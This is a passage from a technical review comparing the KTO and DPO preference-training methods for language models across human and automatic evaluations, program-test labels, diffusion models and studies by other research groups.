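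Advice on KTO's learning rate still varies. Ethayarajh and colleagues now recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the maximum Hugging Face usually advises for a beta of 0.1. A comparison that tests only one rate in this range could underestimate KTO's performance.

### Human judges and smaller datasets

Using one response per prompt halved the training data and barely changed KTO's average. The result was similar when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, where keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's responses to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% when KTO used all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

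The difference was larger when human annotators judged the responses. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred the KTO model's responses to those in the dataset 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. This difference is statistically significant, but the annotators skipped questions that required specialist knowledge, such as programming.

KTO can also work when good examples are scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples when training Llama-7B and raised lambda_D, the weight on good examples, to 13.33. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full dataset. But DPO was easy to beat at this size, because the researchers had found that preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

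Jindal and colleagues ran a similar test on a diffusion language model and adjusted the lambdas so that good and bad examples had equal total weight. Removing good examples hurt much more than removing bad ones. Changing the weights can't replace the variety lost with the discarded examples.

When Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO with only good responses, it did at best slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on the same responses. Its average score was 31.1 with beta at 0.1 and 29.6 with beta at 0.01, compared with 29.7 for supervised fine-tuning.

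They also found that skipping supervised fine-tuning before KTO didn't reduce quality on the two larger Llama models, whereas skipping it before DPO did. Their results for newer models are mixed. On Llama-3 8B, skipping it before KTO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 10.6 to 11.3 but lowered GSM8K from 60.2 to 57.9. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it raised AlpacaEval 2 from 13.0 to 16.6 but lowered BIG-Bench Hard from 32.4 to 20.4. The Qwen model had already been trained to follow instructions, so skipping this step omitted only an extra round of fine-tuning.

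### Labels made from pairs

Splitting a pair labels the loser bad even if it is a good response. Jindal and colleagues used a language model to compare the responses in two datasets with those of the model they planned to train. In kto-mix-14k, a dataset made by splitting pairs, responses labelled good beat the model's 70.1% of the time, and those labelled bad did so 47.3% of the time. On average, the "bad" responses were almost as good as the model's own. In UltraFeedback, the figures were 61.6% and 40.0%.

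Keeping one response per prompt solves only part of this problem. KTO can no longer learn from both sides of a pair, but the label still depends on whether the response beat another one. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a single answer judges it against a personal threshold, often without seeing an alternative.

Turning labels into pairs has a different drawback, which is that it can leave data unused. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model with DPO on mathematics problems by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. They had to skip problems where the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect, which removed roughly half the problems in each batch. KTO could train on those answers, although the study didn't test whether they would help.

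Ethayarajh and colleagues call for testing the trained models by deploying them in real settings. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that training a model towards responses that users praised in chat logs, and away from those they criticised, can make the model worse. A method that works on split pairs may therefore not work on users' feedback.

### Do the theorems explain KTO's results?

Ethayarajh and colleagues give two reasons why KTO might beat DPO on the same data. The first is that a model can predict people's choices perfectly without maximising how much they value the responses. They base this on Theorem 4.2, discussed earlier, in which two reward functions imply the same choices but different values.

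Suppose one reward function gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 3 and 2. Both imply that judges will choose the better response 73% of the time, and both have the same optimal policy. But with beta at 1 and the reference point at zero, the two responses have values of 0.73 and 0.50 under the first function, and 0.95 and 0.88 under the second.

Pairs don't show how high the rewards are, but this limitation can't easily explain KTO's results on split pairs. Splitting a pair produces one good label and one bad label whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 3 and 2, so the labels contain no more information about the level of the rewards than the pair did.

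Ethayarajh and colleagues cite the human evaluation as support because KTO led DPO by 10.8 points when people judged and by 5.2 when GPT-4 did. But if the two results are independent, the 5.6-point difference between those leads has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Their second reason is that KTO handles noisy and contradictory feedback better. Part of the argument is that KTO gives little weight to examples whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. They also use Theorem 4.3, which covers a case where a majority of judges prefer response A to B and a minority prefer B. If the reference model strongly favours B, the optimal DPO policy can still produce B more often than A.

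For example, suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, beta is 0.1, and the reference model produces A 1% of the time and B 99%. The optimal DPO policy multiplies the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. This raises A's probability to only 37%, so the policy still produces B most of the time, even though most judges prefer A.

The paper states its theorem about KTO in two different ways. The main text keeps the wording of earlier versions, in which the optimal KTO policy "will strictly produce" A. The current appendix says more cautiously that a KTO update raises the likelihood of A relative to B. The proof establishes this second claim, assuming that there are only two possible responses, that the lambdas are equal and that the reference point stays fixed during the update.

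An update in the right direction doesn't guarantee that A will become more likely than B. KTO's steps shrink as the log-ratios move away from z0. If A started 50 nats less likely than B, the step on A would fall below 3% of its maximum before the two became equally likely.

DPO's result isn't clearly a mistake either. A 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41, and the policy that gives A 37% of the time is optimal under the RLHF objective because the penalty for drifting from the reference model outweighs such a weak majority. Halving beta to 0.05 would weaken that penalty and raise A's probability to 97%. Always choosing the majority's answer isn't necessarily better, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it conflicts with many theories of fairness.

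*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also takes the theorem as evidence that KTO handles intransitive preferences better, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But such a cycle needs at least three responses, and the theorem covers only two. If the three judgements are equally common, each response wins once and loses once, so its contributions to the first step cancel under both KTO and DPO.

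*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* suggests that DPO should do better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may ignore examples that are hard but correct. None of the paper's experiments varies the amount of noise while holding the rest of the data fixed, so this explanation remains largely untested.

### Comparisons by other groups

Later studies have been less favourable to KTO. In the experiments described earlier, KTO did worse than DPO in most of the BCO paper's tests on paired datasets and had mixed results against DPO in Guo, Li and Chen's tests.

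*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) notes that, in ranking research, pairwise losses often give more robust signals than losses on single items. It describes the reasons for this, and how far they apply to language models, as open questions.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether training on one kind of task carries over to another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, two open models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, and split preference pairs into individually labelled responses for KTO. They used GPT-5-nano to compare the trained models' responses with human-written ones.

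The table shows win rates on two tasks. One is summarising news, a target task for which the preference data came from summaries of Reddit posts. The other is answering engineering questions, a source task whose data came from a Reddit forum on engineering and whose target task was answering cookery questions. The preference data in the last row were also synthetic, with a larger model's responses as good examples and the target dataset's original responses as bad ones.

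| Data for supervised fine-tuning | News, Llama: DPO | News, Llama: KTO | Engineering, Llama: DPO | Engineering, Llama: KTO | Engineering, OLMo: DPO | Engineering, OLMo: KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.1 | 41.0 | 60.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| Source task | 38.3 | 51.1 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Source and target tasks | 68.5 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 59.1 | 55.4 |
| Target task | 56.8 | 56.4 | 59.3 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 56.3 |
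| Synthetic target data | 78.5 | 83.0 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 63.6 | 63.1 |

DPO leads in eight of the 15 comparisons and KTO in seven. On engineering questions, the gap is at most 4 points. On news summaries, it reaches 17 points in DPO's favour without fine-tuning and 13 in KTO's favour after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. Researchers who tested only one of these two news-summary settings could have concluded that either method was clearly better, depending on which setting they chose.

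Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how developers adapt a model to the new task often matters more than the loss. Synthetic data gave both methods their best results in the table for every model and task, but it made the models' responses much less varied.

The automatic judge is another source of uncertainty. On a sample of questions, its choices matched people's 62% to 80% of the time, close to the 69% to 77% of the time that annotators agreed with each other. That is enough to detect large differences, but not to confirm gaps of a few points.

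### Labels from program tests

Programming is a better test of labels on single responses, because a program can pass or fail on its own. These labels are also less noisy than people's preferences, so by Ethayarajh and colleagues' account DPO should have an advantage.

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* generated eight programs per problem from each model it trained. For each problem, it kept at most one program that passed the tests and at most one that failed. DPO trained on these as pairs, while KTO could also use programs without a partner. The table averages pass rates on seven programming benchmarks. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, Step-KTOder, which adds labels for the functions within each program.

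| | Starting model | DPO | KTO | Step-KTOder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 40.8% | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.1% | 51.8% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 49.6% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 54.1% | 54.5% | 54.9% |

KTO and DPO performed about equally well. Across the 28 results, KTO scored higher on 12, DPO scored higher on 8, and they tied on 8. Beta was 0.1 for both, and KTO's learning rate was twice DPO's. The predicted advantage for DPO didn't appear, but neither method improved the models much, so the experiment was unlikely to detect one.

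Function-level labels made a small but fairly consistent difference. To create them, the researchers rewrote a correct solution as several functions and used a language model to generate tests for each. If a program fails because of one function, ordinary KTO makes the whole program less likely. Step-KTOder also makes the faulty function less likely and the correct functions more likely.

The largest relative gains were on the hardest benchmarks. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Step-KTOder raised the pass rate on BigCodeBench Hard from 11.5% to 12.8%. This is only two more problems out of 148, but the pass rate improved in all three repeated runs, from an average of 11.3% to 12.8%.

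The function labels seem to identify faults. In one experiment, replacing the functions labelled bad with correct versions repaired 74.9% of the failing programs, while replacing the same number of functions labelled good repaired only 1.2%. Labels from a language model were much less reliable. GPT-5.4 mini's labels matched the test results for 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed, and training on its labels lowered performance.

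### Diffusion models and robots

KTO is also useful when computing the probability of a response takes a lot of computation. Diffusion language models need repeated random estimates of this probability for each response, so training on single responses instead of pairs roughly halves the computation per example.

Jindal and colleagues used their version of KTO to train LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model. The trained model's responses beat the starting model's 65.9% of the time after training on kto-mix-14k and 62.3% after training on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and a second OpenAI model gave win rates within about 2 percentage points of these.

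Other researchers trained LLaDA-1.5, a version of the same model, on about 350,000 pairs with a form of DPO. It had win rates of 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts. Jindal and colleagues point out that this isn't a direct comparison, because the training data differed. The test prompts came from the same datasets as KTO's training data, which probably helped KTO. The results show that KTO can improve a diffusion model, but showing that it works better than DPO would require a DPO run on the same data.

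*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) adapts KTO for robots that handle deformable objects. The method labels each sample as a winner or loser and can train on batches that contain only winners or only losers.

### Who wrote the responses

The source of the training responses can matter more than whether the feedback comes in pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses it had generated before training and, in a separate run, on new responses generated at every step. They also tested GRPO. GPT-4o judged the models' responses on AlpacaEval 2, with scores adjusted for length.

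| | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO, responses generated before training | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, new responses at every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, new responses at every step | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Training on new responses raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 23 points, more than any gap between KTO and DPO in the comparisons above. On mathematics, DPO with pairs and GRPO with individual right-or-wrong scores performed about equally well. The mathematics training also worked just as well, with a MATH500 score of 58.9%, when the researchers updated the response-generating copy of the model only once every 100 steps.

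Learning from another model's responses had a smaller effect in the programming study. Training DeepSeek-Coder with KTO on a Qwen model's programs instead of its own lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 12.7% to 11.2% but raised its HumanEval score from 79.3% to 80.5%.

By 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues regarded DPO and GRPO as the standard methods for this stage of training. They didn't test KTO, and Ethayarajh and colleagues left its use with newly generated responses to future work.
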